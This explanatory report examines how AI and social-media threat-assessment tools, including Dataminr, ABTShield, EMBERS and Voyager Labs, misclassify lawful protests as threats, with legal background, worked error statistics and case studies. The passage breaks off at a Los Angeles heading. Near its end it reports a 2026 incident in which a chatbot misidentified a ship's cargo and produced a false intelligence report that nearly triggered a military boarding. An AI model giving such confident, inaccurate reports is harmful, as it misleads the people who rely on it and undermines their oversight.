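# AI threat-assessment tools that flag lawful protests and rallies as security risks

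## What threat-assessment tools are, and what counts as a misclassified protest

A threat-assessment tool is software that collects public data, mostly social media posts, and marks posts, people or events as possible dangers. Police forces, military units, universities and federal agencies use these tools to learn early about shootings, fires and riots, but they also receive alerts about many ordinary protests. During the 2020 demonstrations over the police killing of George Floyd, the Minneapolis police received an alert from First Alert, a product that the New York company Dataminr sells to public agencies. The alert included a photograph and the words "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale". Gizmodo reported this alert and another about protesters sitting in a street in a Minnesota suburb.

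A Dataminr executive told staff that June that the work was "situational awareness" rather than surveillance, and that early knowledge of events lets responders save lives. This is partly right, since police have to reroute traffic around a march and do it better with notice. The problem arises when a tool lists a lawful gathering among threats or labels it as one.

In this report, a lawful assembly is a protest, rally, march or meeting that the law protects, even if it is angry, unpopular or inconvenient. Misclassification means labelling such an assembly, or someone who took part in it, as a security risk without evidence of planned violence or other serious crime. The same definition applies whatever the cause, whether the event is a rally for Gaza or a fundraiser for Donald Trump's supporters.

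### Four kinds of tool, and who buys them

Event alerts are the best documented kind. An alert is a message from the tool, or from an analyst using it, that tells an agency about a post, a person or an event. In a sales sheet for the National Guard, Dataminr (2024) describes First Alert as artificial intelligence that scans more than a million public sources for "high-impact events". The company's customers include newsrooms, local police and the Department of Defense. Campus police also buy alert services. The Intercept (2025) obtained emails in which Dataminr alerted the Los Angeles police to more than 50 protests between October 2023 and April 2024, at least a dozen of them before they began. Dataminr tells police in its marketing that 30,000 people working around the clock would get through only 1% of the data it takes in each day, which weakens its long-standing argument that it only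 passes on public news any user could find.

Other tools assess individuals, and may give each person a threat score, a number or colour that ranks how dangerous they are thought to be. The likely buyers are police officers who want to know whom they are about to meet and immigration officials who vet applicants. The State Department's 2025 plan to use AI to examine student-visa holders' social media also belongs in this category, whether or not it produces scores, because it assesses individuals. Vendors disclose little about how any of these products work. A wrong score can affect a person in a later encounter that has nothing to do with a rally, whereas an alert about the rally is out of date by the next morning.

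Sentiment trackers measure whether posts from many accounts are positive or negative about a subject, and narrative trackers measure how a storyline spreads across those accounts. Most documented buyers are federal agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) lists a 2025 call by Immigration and Customs Enforcement for AI to monitor "social media sentiment", and the US Postal Service's use of AI tools in 2021 to follow right-leaning accounts that discussed protests against lockdowns and 5G. The group is an advocacy organisation that wants Congress to bar police agencies that take federal money from analysing the sentiment of whole populations. Its central objection is hard to dismiss, because dislike of an agency is an opinion, and a tool that sorts people by it sorts them by viewpoint before anyone has looked at what they did.

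In the United States, written intelligence bulletins often come from fusion centres, offices that pool information from local, state and federal agencies and send bulletins back to them. A bulletin can carry a tool's findings to hundreds of officers who never see the tool, and they may act on it as they would on an alert. Agencies mostly write and exchange bulletins, but some buy them. Pennsylvania's homeland security office, for example, paid a private firm for reports on groups that included anti-fracking activists, and the governor apologised for it in 2010.

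### What can go wrong, and who got it wrong

The most obvious error is to label a lawful event dangerous. In November 2023, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota received a message about an event in town featuring Turning Point Action, a pro-Trump group. Federal Times (2023) reported that the message described the group as an "alt-right organization" and warned airmen that taking part could jeopardise their military service. According to Minot Air Force Base's *Unofficial message clarification* (2023), security officials then recategorised the event as a local political fundraiser "with no security concerns".

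An agency can also report a lawful event through a channel meant for threats without writing anything false. In July 2026 a fusion centre in Orange County, California, circulated a bulletin about opposition to Flock, a surveillance-camera company, at city council meetings. *Cops Warned to Look for 'Suspicious Behavior' From People Opposing Flock* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the bulletin's finding of "no specific and credible threats". The analysts still told police that extremists might see council meetings as a target, and listed crowded rooms, parking trouble and the presence of reporters among the possible public safety risks. Much of that is sensible event planning, and the same list might have alarmed nobody if a town clerk had sent it.

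Finally, a tool may report false facts about a real event. The journalist Talia Jane told The Intercept that Dataminr had blamed protesters for closing a Manhattan road that police had closed. A lieutenant at the D.C. Metropolitan Police Department (2020) complained to Dataminr about "another bad geocoded event" after First Alert placed in Washington something that the lieutenant believed had happened in Baltimore. Such errors can lead to a protest being mislabelled, since a march looks more disorderly if it is reported to have closed a road.

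These errors need different remedies. An agency can withdraw a false label or correct a wrong address, but every line of the Orange County bulletin may be accurate, so the only remedy there is to stop sending such notices through that channel.

The right fix also depends on whether the error began in the software, with an analyst, or in a policy that both followed. The Baltimore alert looks like a software error, since software commonly assigns posts their map locations, though the email does not prove it. Testing and a changed filter would address that error. People made the mistake at Minot. An Air Force spokesperson, quoted in a letter that The Daily Signal reported, explained that a Security Forces member had raised a concern and that a master sergeant had then warned colleagues "without appropriate coordination". That account does not explain what the "incorrect data" behind the message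 was, but it does point to training and a second reader as remedies, since a better algorithm would not have prevented an unofficial text message.

Misclassification is harder to spot when it results from deliberate policy, because nothing malfunctions. In December 2025 the fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department issued a bulletin on threats to AI data centres. Its analysts found violent talk online, including discussion of explosives, but conceded they had no specific information about plans to attack local sites. They listed more "disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts, and extensive criticism of higher utility bills among the indicators of an increased threat, according to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026). A police spokesperson replied that such assessments do not characterise lawful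 activity as criminal conduct. The centre may well see it that way, but an officer who follows the list will count a complaint about an electricity bill as a sign of increased threat, and retraining won't change that until someone rewrites the list.

A mistake by a product labeled "AI" may have been made by a person. In October 2020, Dataminr insiders told The Intercept (2020) that human analysts running endless keyword searches did most of the monitoring. Three years later, a Dataminr account manager emailed Los Angeles officers about a rally planned outside the Israeli consulate. The rally was peaceful. It is therefore unclear from the Lake & Lyndale alert alone whether a program or a person chose the post.

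The alert also doesn't show whether the company would consider it an error. Dataminr told staff to look for lethal force, property damage, and widespread arson or looting at the protests, according to internal documents that The Intercept (2020) described in July 2020. An alert about a peaceful protest would violate those instructions, but it would be what the customer ordered in a feed titled "demonstrations", which the Los Angeles police later had. The 2020 documents did not specify whether the instructions served police clients or news clients. Anyone who investigates a bad alert therefore needs the instructions and the customer's settings as well as the alert.

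### Where the law draws the line

The legal distinction between threats and protected speech and assembly comes mainly from three US Supreme Court decisions. They concern punishment and money damages, so none of them forbids an officer to read a public post, but they define much of what a threat-assessment tool should detect.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm. The film showed hooded figures, some with firearms, burning a cross, and the leader saying that there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio had convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker directs it at producing imminent lawless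 action and it is likely to do so. Talk of revenge at some unspecified time does not meet that test, so the speech was not a crime, though police could reasonably take an interest in the guns.

A true threat differs from incitement because the speaker need not urge anyone to do anything. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) involved a man who sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of them imagining harm to her. The Court described true threats as serious expressions that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it. To convict, the state must also prove that the speaker was reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his words as threatening violence. The Court requires more than recklessness for incitement because incitement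 is so close to ordinary political advocacy.

Software can at best gather evidence for part of this test. It has access to the words, and perhaps some of the thread around them, but not to the speaker's awareness of how others would take them. The Brennan Center's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring* (2024) found that many tools often rely on key words and phrases, which can make talk about a video game look like a threat. Human readers also make mistakes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a concurrence that FindLaw reproduces, warned that people at the fringes of society have more to fear because others are more likely to find their rhetoric threatening, and that outsiders can misread the language of religious and cultural minorities.

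The remaining US rule, on crowds, is that the state may not hold a person liable merely for belonging to a group in which some members were violent. It has to show that the group itself had unlawful goals and that the person specifically intended to further them. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had begun a boycott of white merchants in 1966, and some supporters used violence, including firing shots at houses and throwing a brick through a windshield. A state judge made nearly all the defendants jointly liable for seven years of the merchants' losses. The Supreme Court rejected this, while holding that the Constitution does not protect violence and that those who commit it can be held liable for it. It relied on *Healy v. James*, an earlier case in which it had held that a state college could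 not refuse to recognise a student group merely because the group was affiliated with a national organisation that had a record of campus violence.

Raising the threat score of everyone at a march because one marcher threw a bottle relies on an inference that the Supreme Court rejected in *Claiborne Hardware*. That case concerned damages, so applying its rule to risk labels is an argument by analogy. But the reason for the rule applies to both, because presence in a crowd is weak evidence of what a person intends.

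The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* sets out a more detailed international standard. It interprets a treaty that the United States has ratified, though US courts do not treat the committee's comments as binding. It defines violence as typically meaning physical force against others that is likely to cause injury, death or serious damage to property. Pushing, shoving and blocking traffic do not count. Authorities should presume that an assembly is peaceful, and should not attribute isolated violence to the other participants or the organisers. A mask does not by itself show violent intent, and a helmet is not necessarily enough to show it. The same protection covers the protest and the online work of planning and publicising it.

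The word "lawful" leaves unclear how to classify a march held without a permit. Such a march may break a local ordinance, but the committee holds that failure to meet such requirements does not on its own remove peaceful participants' protection. A missing permit is also not evidence of planned violence or other serious crime, so a tool that flags the march as a security risk for that reason alone has misclassified it.

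The committee accepts that surveillance technology can protect the public by detecting threats of violence. But it also holds that combing social media for information about participants can violate their privacy even when the assembly is public, and it wants independent scrutiny of any decision to collect such data.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert about something that was not a threat. Los Angeles police received several under the heading "L.A. Threats and Disruptions" that were tweets by Taylor Swift fans angry at Ticketmaster. A miss, or false negative, is a real threat that produced no alert. The Washington lieutenant who complained about the false alarm over the Baltimore event added in the same email that officers had found "a big January 6th protest" by hand before First Alert picked it up, some two weeks before the attack on the Capitol. That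 was a miss, or at best a late alert.

The invented figures below show how the terms fit together. Suppose that a tool examines 1,000 events, of which 10 involve a real threat.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real threat | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| No threat | 40 (false alarms) | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that involve a real threat, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 in 48, or about 17%. The tool caught 8 of the 10 real threats, but 40 of its 48 alerts were wrong.

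The figures in such a table depend on what counts as a correct alert. A vendor could score the Lake & Lyndale alert as a success because it reported a protest that did take place. A police force that bought the tool to find threats should score the same alert as a false alarm. A precision figure is of little use to a buyer until the vendor discloses which definition it used.

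## How the software turns a post about a rally into a threat alert

Most threat-assessment tools follow roughly the same steps. They collect posts, keep those that mention certain words or places, and sort what remains into categories. Some then link the people who wrote the posts to other accounts and score them. The agency then receives an alert, and an analyst may write a bulletin from it. Vendors keep most of the details to themselves, but an academic paper, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014), describes the design of one such system at length. The system forecast protests in ten Latin American countries and was funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

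In a hypothetical example, the organiser of a lawful march posts, "we're going to shut this city down on Saturday." She expects a big crowd and some closed streets. She doesn't name her cause, so the post could come from truckers angry about fuel taxes or students angry about a war.

### Collecting the posts

A tool gets posts by buying a feed of them or by scraping (automatically copying) public pages. EMBERS got tweets from a commercial supplier, Datasift, which attached details from each user's profile. The system reduced about 15 gigabytes of data a day to about 40 warnings.

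ABTShield, a product of the Polish company EDGE NPD, threw away much less. The Los Angeles police tried it in October and November 2020. According to the Brennan Center's *Documents Reveal LAPD Collected Millions of Tweets from Users Nationwide*, EDGE NPD said it collected about 200 million tweets during the trial, and it sent the police nearly 2 million. The volume overwhelmed the system on the first day, and the company capped its deliveries at 10,000 tweets per topic per day. The police still received almost 70,000 a day on average. An officer who gave each tweet five seconds would need about 97 hours to read one day's delivery.

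The organiser's post loses most of its context at this stage. According to the Brennan Center, each row in the spreadsheets that ABTShield sent the police contained a tweet's text, its topic tags, the author's username, a link and the number of people who had seen the tweet. (The police blacked out the usernames and links before releasing the files.) An officer could follow the link, but the row included none of the surrounding conversation.

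The collection also seems to have broken Twitter's rules. Twitter had banned developers from using its data for surveillance after learning about an earlier firm, Geofeedia, that worked for police. Geofeedia had run searches for the same department in 2016.

### Keywords, places and dates

The simplest filter keeps a post if it contains a word on a list. The Los Angeles police and EDGE NPD wrote ABTShield's list together, under six topics that included civil unrest, potential danger, and white nationalism and domestic extremism. The civil unrest terms included "protest", "solidarity" and "lives matter". The organiser's post contains none of these, but a neighbour's post saying "bring the kids to our peaceful protest" would have matched on the word "protest".

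According to the Brennan Center, 20 vague terms produced slightly over 75% of all keyword hits. The term "lives matter" matches posts that say "Blue Lives Matter" in support of the police as well as posts supporting Black Lives Matter. The centre infers that the police mainly wanted the Black Lives Matter posts, because "Blue Lives Matter" was already listed under a different topic. An officer's email gives this inference some support. The officer granted that "MANY legitimate voices" used the phrase BLM, but thought it "wise" to include it because Russians had reportedly bought Facebook advertisements aimed at Black communities before the 2016 election. Foreign manipulation is a reasonable concern, but a keyword search can't detect it, because a Russian troll and a Los Angeles teacher may type the same three words.

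Morrissy (2021) reported in *Anime, Game Tweets Tagged "Potential Danger"* that ABTShield gave that tag to tweets about anime and video games. The department nonetheless praised ABTShield as a "powerful tool" for separating signal from noise. The software matched the protest terms correctly, so the error in that case lay with the people who chose them.

British police had a more careful method. *Managing ‘Threats’* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2015) found that officers searched posts about protests for "threat words" such as "guns", "flares" and "knife". *Prediction, pre-emption and limits to dissent* (Dencik, Hintz and Carey, 2017), which draws on interviews with five senior members of the police, reports that officers wrote a new list for each event and tried to allow for double meanings. One gave the example of "flares", which can mean trousers or the kind that people set off. The software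 put the matching posts into a document, an officer read them, and perhaps one post went into an intelligence report.

Five interviews from 2015 can't show how well this worked, and the police had reasons to describe it favourably. Still, a list of weapons relates more directly to danger than the word "solidarity" does, and a person read the results. The keyword search fails when the protest is about the weapon. Posts about a march against knife crime match "knife", and "guns" matches posts about rallies for gun rights and for gun control.

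After analysing the words in a post, the tool has to work out the place. The EMBERS team estimated that about 5% of tweets carry coordinates, and one of the British officers put the figure at under 2%. EMBERS therefore looked first for coordinates, then for a place the user had selected, and finally for place names in the user's profile and the tweet. "This city" doesn't name a place, so the software would fall back on the profile. If the organiser had moved from Denver to Tulsa without updating her profile, the software would place her march in Denver.

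The software also has to work out which calendar date "Saturday" refers to. The part of EMBERS that looked for planned protests required a future date and a phrase from its list, such as "plan to strike", in the same sentence. A tweet also needed at least 20 retweets. The organiser's post would pass if the list included some form of "shut down" and enough people shared it. The researchers added the retweet rule to avoid erroneous alerts, and it probably removed a lot of idle talk. But it also made a popular march more likely to produce an alert than an unpopular one, regardless of what either crowd intended.

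Faults in reading dates also caused EMBERS to miss protests. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) explains that Mexican protesters wrote 1 December as "#1Dmx", which the software could not recognise as a date. The system forecast a nationwide event that day but missed the individual cities and the scale. In Brazil it underestimated the huge protests of March 2015 after its developers had simply translated its Spanish date rules into Portuguese. The developers later corrected the Portuguese fault.

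### Classifying what the post says

A supervised classifier is a program that learns categories from examples that people have labelled. EMBERS used a standard type, naive Bayes, to predict what a protest would be about, who would take part and whether it would be violent. For each category, a naive Bayes classifier multiplies the category's share of the training examples by the frequency of each of the post's words within that category:

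P(category | words) ∝ P(category) × P(word 1 | category) × P(word 2 | category) × …

Suppose 20% of the examples describe violent protests, and "shut down" makes up 6 of every 1,000 terms in those examples and 1 of every 1,000 in the rest. If the other words are equally common in both groups, the violent category scores 0.2 × 0.006 = 0.0012 and the peaceful one 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008. The classifier then raises the chance of violence from 20% to 60% (0.0012 out of a total of 0.002) because of one phrase. These figures are invented, but the method uses the same arithmetic. It is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others, so "we won't shut this city down" would score almost the same.

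The training labels matter as much as the formula. If reporters mostly use "shut down" in stories about riots, the program will learn to link the phrase with riots, even when an organiser uses it. Image classifiers have the same weakness. One may correctly detect smoke in a photograph of a march, but the smoke could have come from a burning car or a food stall.

Sentiment analysis sorts posts by mood. One of the British officers called it "over-rated", and Dencik and colleagues found that it was too crude at the time to guide tactics during an event. Another officer said that the police might change tactics if a crowd's language was very negative about them. A march against police misconduct will be negative about the police throughout, as will a march of gun owners angry about a raid, though the officer's approach is understandable when a crowd is turning on officers. Many of the tools came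 from marketing, where companies want to find everyone who dislikes their products. One interviewee described part of the police's monitoring as looking for "reputational risks for the force".

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, should handle the organiser's post better than any of these. It can use the whole sentence, and the rest of the thread if the tool supplies it, and organisers promise to shut cities down so often that the model should recognise the idiom. The result still depends heavily on the instruction. If an agency mistakenly asks for posts that suggest disruption when it means violence, the model will be right to select this one.

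### Forecasting the event

Other methods detect patterns across many posts. One EMBERS model counted tweets that contained at least three terms from a list of 614 words, 192 phrases and the names of public figures and parties. It combined the counts with news coverage, exchange rates and the number of people using Tor, software that hides a user's location, to calculate the probability of unrest. A single post has little effect on such a model's estimate, but a well-advertised march affects it by raising the counts, just as a developing riot would.

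Another model built its own vocabulary. It started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found the terms that appeared alongside them, searched again with those, and repeated this three to five times until the list stopped changing. In Venezuela it found protests over a toilet paper shortage, which a fixed list of terms would have missed. The same method makes it hard to keep a filter neutral, because a search that starts with "march" can end up following the vocabulary of one particular grievance.

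EMBERS was good at forecasting that protests would happen. Analysts at MITRE, an independent research organisation, compared its warnings with a monthly list of protests they compiled from newspapers. The results below are from Muthiah and colleagues. Recall is the share of real events that the system forecast, so a recall of 0.80 means it missed one event in five.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
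|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The second year shows the usual trade-off. A system that holds back doubtful warnings issues fewer false ones but misses more events, and the operators could adjust that balance. Precision also varied widely between countries. In the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues examined, it was 0.69 overall, but 0.45 in Brazil and 1.0 in Paraguay.

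None of these figures measures danger. A warning counted as correct if it could be paired with a reported protest in the same country, within seven days of the predicted date, and if it came before the newspaper report. (A stricter version added a limit of 300 kilometres.) A separate quality score, from 0 to 4, measured how well the details matched:

Quality = date score + location score + event-type score + population score

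Each part is worth up to one point. The event-type score has three levels: whether unrest occurs, what it is about and whether it is violent. If each level counts for a third, as in the researchers' formula for location, EMBERS could wrongly forecast violence at the organiser's march and still score about 3.67 out of 4. A police chief therefore cannot tell from a precision of 0.87 how often marches labelled "violent" turned violent.

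Another reason not to read these results as success at finding threats is that the largest protests are mostly planned, and their organisers have to publicise the time and place. About 68% of the warnings that EMBERS issued during Brazil's mass protests of June 2013 came from the model that searched for such announcements, and the system missed the onset of those protests. People planning an attack have good reason to keep it secret, so the method works best on organisers who have nothing to hide. Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such forecasts. They also argue that a government with advance notice of a grievance might respond before anyone has to march, which is a real benefit if the forecast goes to the transport ministry as well as the police.

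Later studies use newer methods, and their figures are easy to misread. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025) describes a system that looks for future protests in news articles. The paper reports precision of 64.3%, recall of 63% and accuracy of 87% for identifying the people and organisations connected with an event, which is a narrower task than forecasting one. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to ignore something, so it can be high when most candidates are irrelevant. A buyer who heard only "87% accurate" would not expect about one in three of the selected items to be wrong.

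*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) forecast the next day's protest activity during the 2024 uprising. Its models performed strongly in a fair test, in which they were always trained on earlier days and tested on later ones. Recent, visible state brutality was the best predictor of escalation. One uprising is thin evidence for a general rule, but the finding suggests that tools that look only at protesters' posts can miss the most useful information, which in this case was what the authorities had done.

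Language models have had less success with forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked several of them to predict whether conflict in a country would escalate, ease, stay stable or remain absent over the next month. Precision averaged across the categories was often below 0.3, though one model reached 0.44 in one setting. Random guesses among four categories would average about 0.25. The task involved armed conflict rather than protest, and models have improved a great deal since, so an agency would need to test a current one before drawing conclusions.

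*From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a study of roadblocks in Bolivia, describes a shift towards hybrid systems, in which statistical models capture regular patterns and language processing handles what is left over. It also notes that most research concerns English-language settings or events that attract international attention. A tool's results on a famous uprising may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform on a Saturday march in a small city.

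### Linking accounts and scoring people

Some tools also assess the people behind the posts and events. The British officers looked for "influencers", using measures such as followers and retweets, but Dencik and colleagues found that in interviews the officers did not clearly distinguish influencers from organisers. Police sometimes visited organisers they did not suspect of any crime to ask how police could help a protest go safely. Some organisers would welcome such a visit, and others would take it as a warning. One officer questioned the category, asking whether being an influencer made someone a bad person.

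Influence is hard to compute. EMBERS counted one user as having influenced another if the second followed the first and posted on the same topic shortly afterwards. It could therefore count a user as having influenced a follower when both were posting about something they had heard on the radio. The organiser of the invented march, whose post many people have shared, would rank high on any such measure.

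The Brennan Center's *LAPD Documents Show What One Social Media Surveillance Firm Promises Police* (2021) describes sales material from Voyager Labs, a company that sells social media analysis to police. Voyager claimed to assess the strength of people's beliefs, and the "passion" they felt, from their posts, their online friends and people they had no direct connection with. It said its software could give a person a colour-coded score for "ties to or affinity for Islamic fundamentalism or extremism", with no human review.

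Voyager sent the Los Angeles police two case studies. One was a retrospective analysis of Adam Alsahli, who attacked a naval air station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in May 2020. By Voyager's account, the analysis relied heavily on ordinary religious themes and on his Arab heritage and language. Starting from a known attacker makes almost any trait look like a warning sign. Testing whether a trait predicts violence requires counting the people who share it and never attack anyone, and in this case there are many millions of them.

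The other case study concerned Bahgat Saber, an activist who had urged his followers to infect Egyptian consular officials with Covid-19. Police could reasonably take an interest in him, but Voyager extracted the public profiles of nearly 4,000 of his Facebook friends, without any suspicion that they had broken the law. When it found no "extremist threat" among them, it examined the friends' own connections and suggested that these strangers' ideologies indicated Saber's.

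If the software keeps widening its search until it finds an account that looks extreme, it will usually find one. If an organiser had 4,000 friends, and each had 300 friends of their own with no overlap, a search of those friends' friends would cover 1.2 million accounts, and it would be surprising if none of them looked extreme. Social media contacts include cousins, former classmates and people someone met once at a party. One friend's angry acquaintance could be enough to change the colour of the organiser's score.

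These documents show what the company promised but do not establish how its software performed in use. Better data would not fix the design flaw they reveal, because even a perfectly accurate "affinity" score would measure a belief, and a person may lawfully hold extreme beliefs without planning anything. The Brennan Center adds that there is no evidence that either software or people can predict rare events such as terrorist attacks from language and images on social media.

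### Writing the alert and the bulletin

By the time an alert goes out, several of its fields have usually been filled with guesses. When an EMBERS model could not predict the city, the type of event or the group involved, the system filled in a value that was likely based on past records. It could also replace an improbable city with a more probable one nearby. This makes sense for a forecaster who wants the best average score. But the event type included whether a protest would be violent, so the system could in principle label a march "violent" because of the city's history, even if the organisers had given no hint of violence.

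EMBERS also wrote up its warnings in English. Muthiah and colleagues reproduce one that forecast a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014. It gives a statistical value to fourteen decimal places, which makes the warning look far more exact than it was. It also mentions an opposition leader "calling for peaceful demonstration" and dates one event to December 2014, ten months after the forecast. The prediction of violence had some basis, since the text also records that three people had been killed in the city's protests days before.

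A small community meeting can be enough to produce a worrying alert. In May 2022, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition invited a speaker from the Brennan Center to its weekly meeting in Los Angeles, which included a panel on police monitoring of social media. NC4, a company that supplies alerts to the police, listed the meeting as a "Planned Protest" and warned of possible disruptions nearby. The speaker, who described the alert in an article for the Brennan Center (2022), was not a neutral witness, but the alert itself supports the complaint. The meeting was misclassified, though the record does not show whether a program or an analyst at NC4 was responsible.

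Language models now also help write the finished documents. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises public and commercially available data and answers questions about it. The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, recommended treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. That advice is sensible but difficult to follow once the model's output appears in an official template.

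An incident in spring 2026, though unrelated to protests, shows why. During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

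Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN, whose account rests on four anonymous sources, could not establish what the ship was carrying. By that account, the software made the original error and the analyst passed it on without catching it. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

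The format was harmful here because readers could not tell a chatbot's guess from an analyst's finding. A bulletin about the invented march could mislead in the same way: "A high-influence organiser plans to shut down the city on Saturday. Assessed likelihood of violence: 60%." The first sentence is based on a retweet count and a figure of speech, and the percentage is based on one phrase in a classifier's training examples. An officer who reads only the bulletin cannot know this.

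EMBERS archived everything that passed through it, so an analyst could open any warning and see which messages and models had produced it. The British officers could not inspect their commercial tools this way, and one of them said that the algorithm behind the searches was "beyond us". With a record like EMBERS's, an analyst could trace the 60% back to a single post, read it, and call the organiser to ask which streets she expects to fill.

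## Protests flagged by police, fusion centres and the postal service

Agencies rarely publish the alerts they receive. Journalists, campaigners and auditors uncovered most of the known cases, usually by obtaining records, which often don't show whether software or a person flagged the protest.

### Dataminr and the 2020 racial-justice protests

Dataminr first built its service for hedge funds that wanted to trade on news before it spread. Twitter, an early investor, let the company use its "firehose", a stream of every public tweet.

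The alert about Lake & Lyndale was one of several that Minneapolis police received. The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* describes another from 31 May 2020, six days after Floyd's murder. Someone had tweeted a photograph of a "peaceful protest outside US Bank Stadium", and Dataminr's staff captioned it with the protesters' location, the 400 block of Chicago Avenue. A company spokesperson had earlier said the police service covered "emergency events, such as natural disasters, fires, explosions and shootings". The tweet mentioned no emergency, so the alert was a false alarm by that standard.

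People wrote the caption, but it is unclear whether they or a program selected the tweet. A source with direct knowledge of the work told The Intercept that Dataminr was tracking protests "at the request of the police". If so, the software and the analysts did what the police wanted, and the mistake was the request itself. The Intercept did not report what officers did with the alerts.

Dataminr denied that any of this was surveillance. Its spokesperson Kerry McGee, when shown one of the forwarded tweets, said the company had flagged it because of traffic problems and that a local news organisation would also cover a blocked intersection. That explanation is reasonable for a blocked intersection but harder to apply to the stadium tweet, or to the schedule Dataminr's staff kept of dozens of upcoming protests, from Detroit to York, Pennsylvania.

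Treating alerts as news also lets rumours through. On 28 May Dataminr told the Minneapolis police that the commentator Candace Owens had claimed the investor George Soros funded the protesters. Owens had made the claim, but The Intercept describes it as discredited. An officer who believed it might have mistaken local protesters for paid ones.

### The people behind the alerts

Four insiders told The Intercept, for *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police*, that teams of "Domain Experts" at Dataminr wrote alerts under pressure to meet quotas. They said people did most of the monitoring, but McGee said AI alone generated 97% of the company's alerts. Both could be right, because Dataminr also serves companies and newsrooms, and McGee did not say what share of the alerts sent to police was generated by AI alone.

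According to one insider, analysts used biased keywords to build streams for police, the police tweeted about the crimes they found, and the analysts then picked up those tweets. This would make the keywords seem to work well, whatever they missed elsewhere. The insiders were mostly talking about gang monitoring. One said that Chicago gangs got more attention than the Three Percenters, a right-wing militia movement. Dataminr denied that race affected its alerts.

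Dataminr also said that it builds nothing custom for governments and that they all use the same product. Yet in a 2019 presentation to the FBI, it advertised "topic selection" and "geographic filters". Dataminr saw no contradiction, and there may be none if every customer chooses from the same pool of alerts. But a customer can then receive many protest alerts because of the topics it chose, even if the software has no fault.

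### Abortion-rights protests and the US Marshals

Something similar seems to have happened at the US Marshals Service, which protects federal courts and judges. The Intercept's *U.S. Marshals Spied on Abortion Protesters Using Dataminr* (2023) draws on alerts from April to July 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had guaranteed a right to abortion. Dataminr alerted the Marshals to dozens of protests, many of them for abortion rights. One was outside a Manhattan church where anti-abortion activists held a regular event. Dataminr sent five updates about that protest in 47 minutes, although the nearest courthouse was well over a mile away.

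Other alerts were much more relevant to the agency's job. Dataminr reported a planned march to the home of Justice Clarence Thomas and protests near the homes of Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. That June, police arrested an armed man near Kavanaugh's house after he threatened to kill the justice. The Marshals had good reason to want notice of any crowd heading to a judge's home, even if nearly everyone in it was peaceful.

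The Marshals' choice of topics probably caused most of the excess, because a topic that catches any mention of an official will collect praise and criticism from all sides. They subscribed to subjects such as "SCOTUS Mentions" (the Supreme Court) and "Federal Courthouses and Personnel Hazards_V2", and The Intercept infers that they were not looking for abortion rallies in particular. The alerts also included a reader's comment saying "God Bless Gov. Youngkin", about Virginia's Republican governor, and another accusing Donald Trump of hiding from responsibility for January 6th.

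Some errors came from misreading posts rather than from breadth. Dataminr alerted the Marshals when a fan account for the actor Timothée Chalamet tweeted "i would destroy the met gala", meaning roughly that he would steal the show. It also alerted them to a supposed Telegram mention of the New Jersey magistrate judge Jessica S. Allen; the message was actually spam about an investment adviser called Jessica Allen. Both errors look like a program matching words without understanding them, but an analyst hurrying through keyword searches could have made the same mistakes.

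A few messages did deserve closer attention, including one urging readers to burn down anti-abortion organisations and another telling Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, "we're coming for you". The Intercept found that such messages made up a small fraction of the alerts and lacked useful detail. It is unknown what the Marshals did with any of them, and they did not respond to The Intercept. Dataminr said that First Alert followed Twitter's policies and helped first responders reach emergencies sooner.

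### Los Angeles, 2023 to 2024

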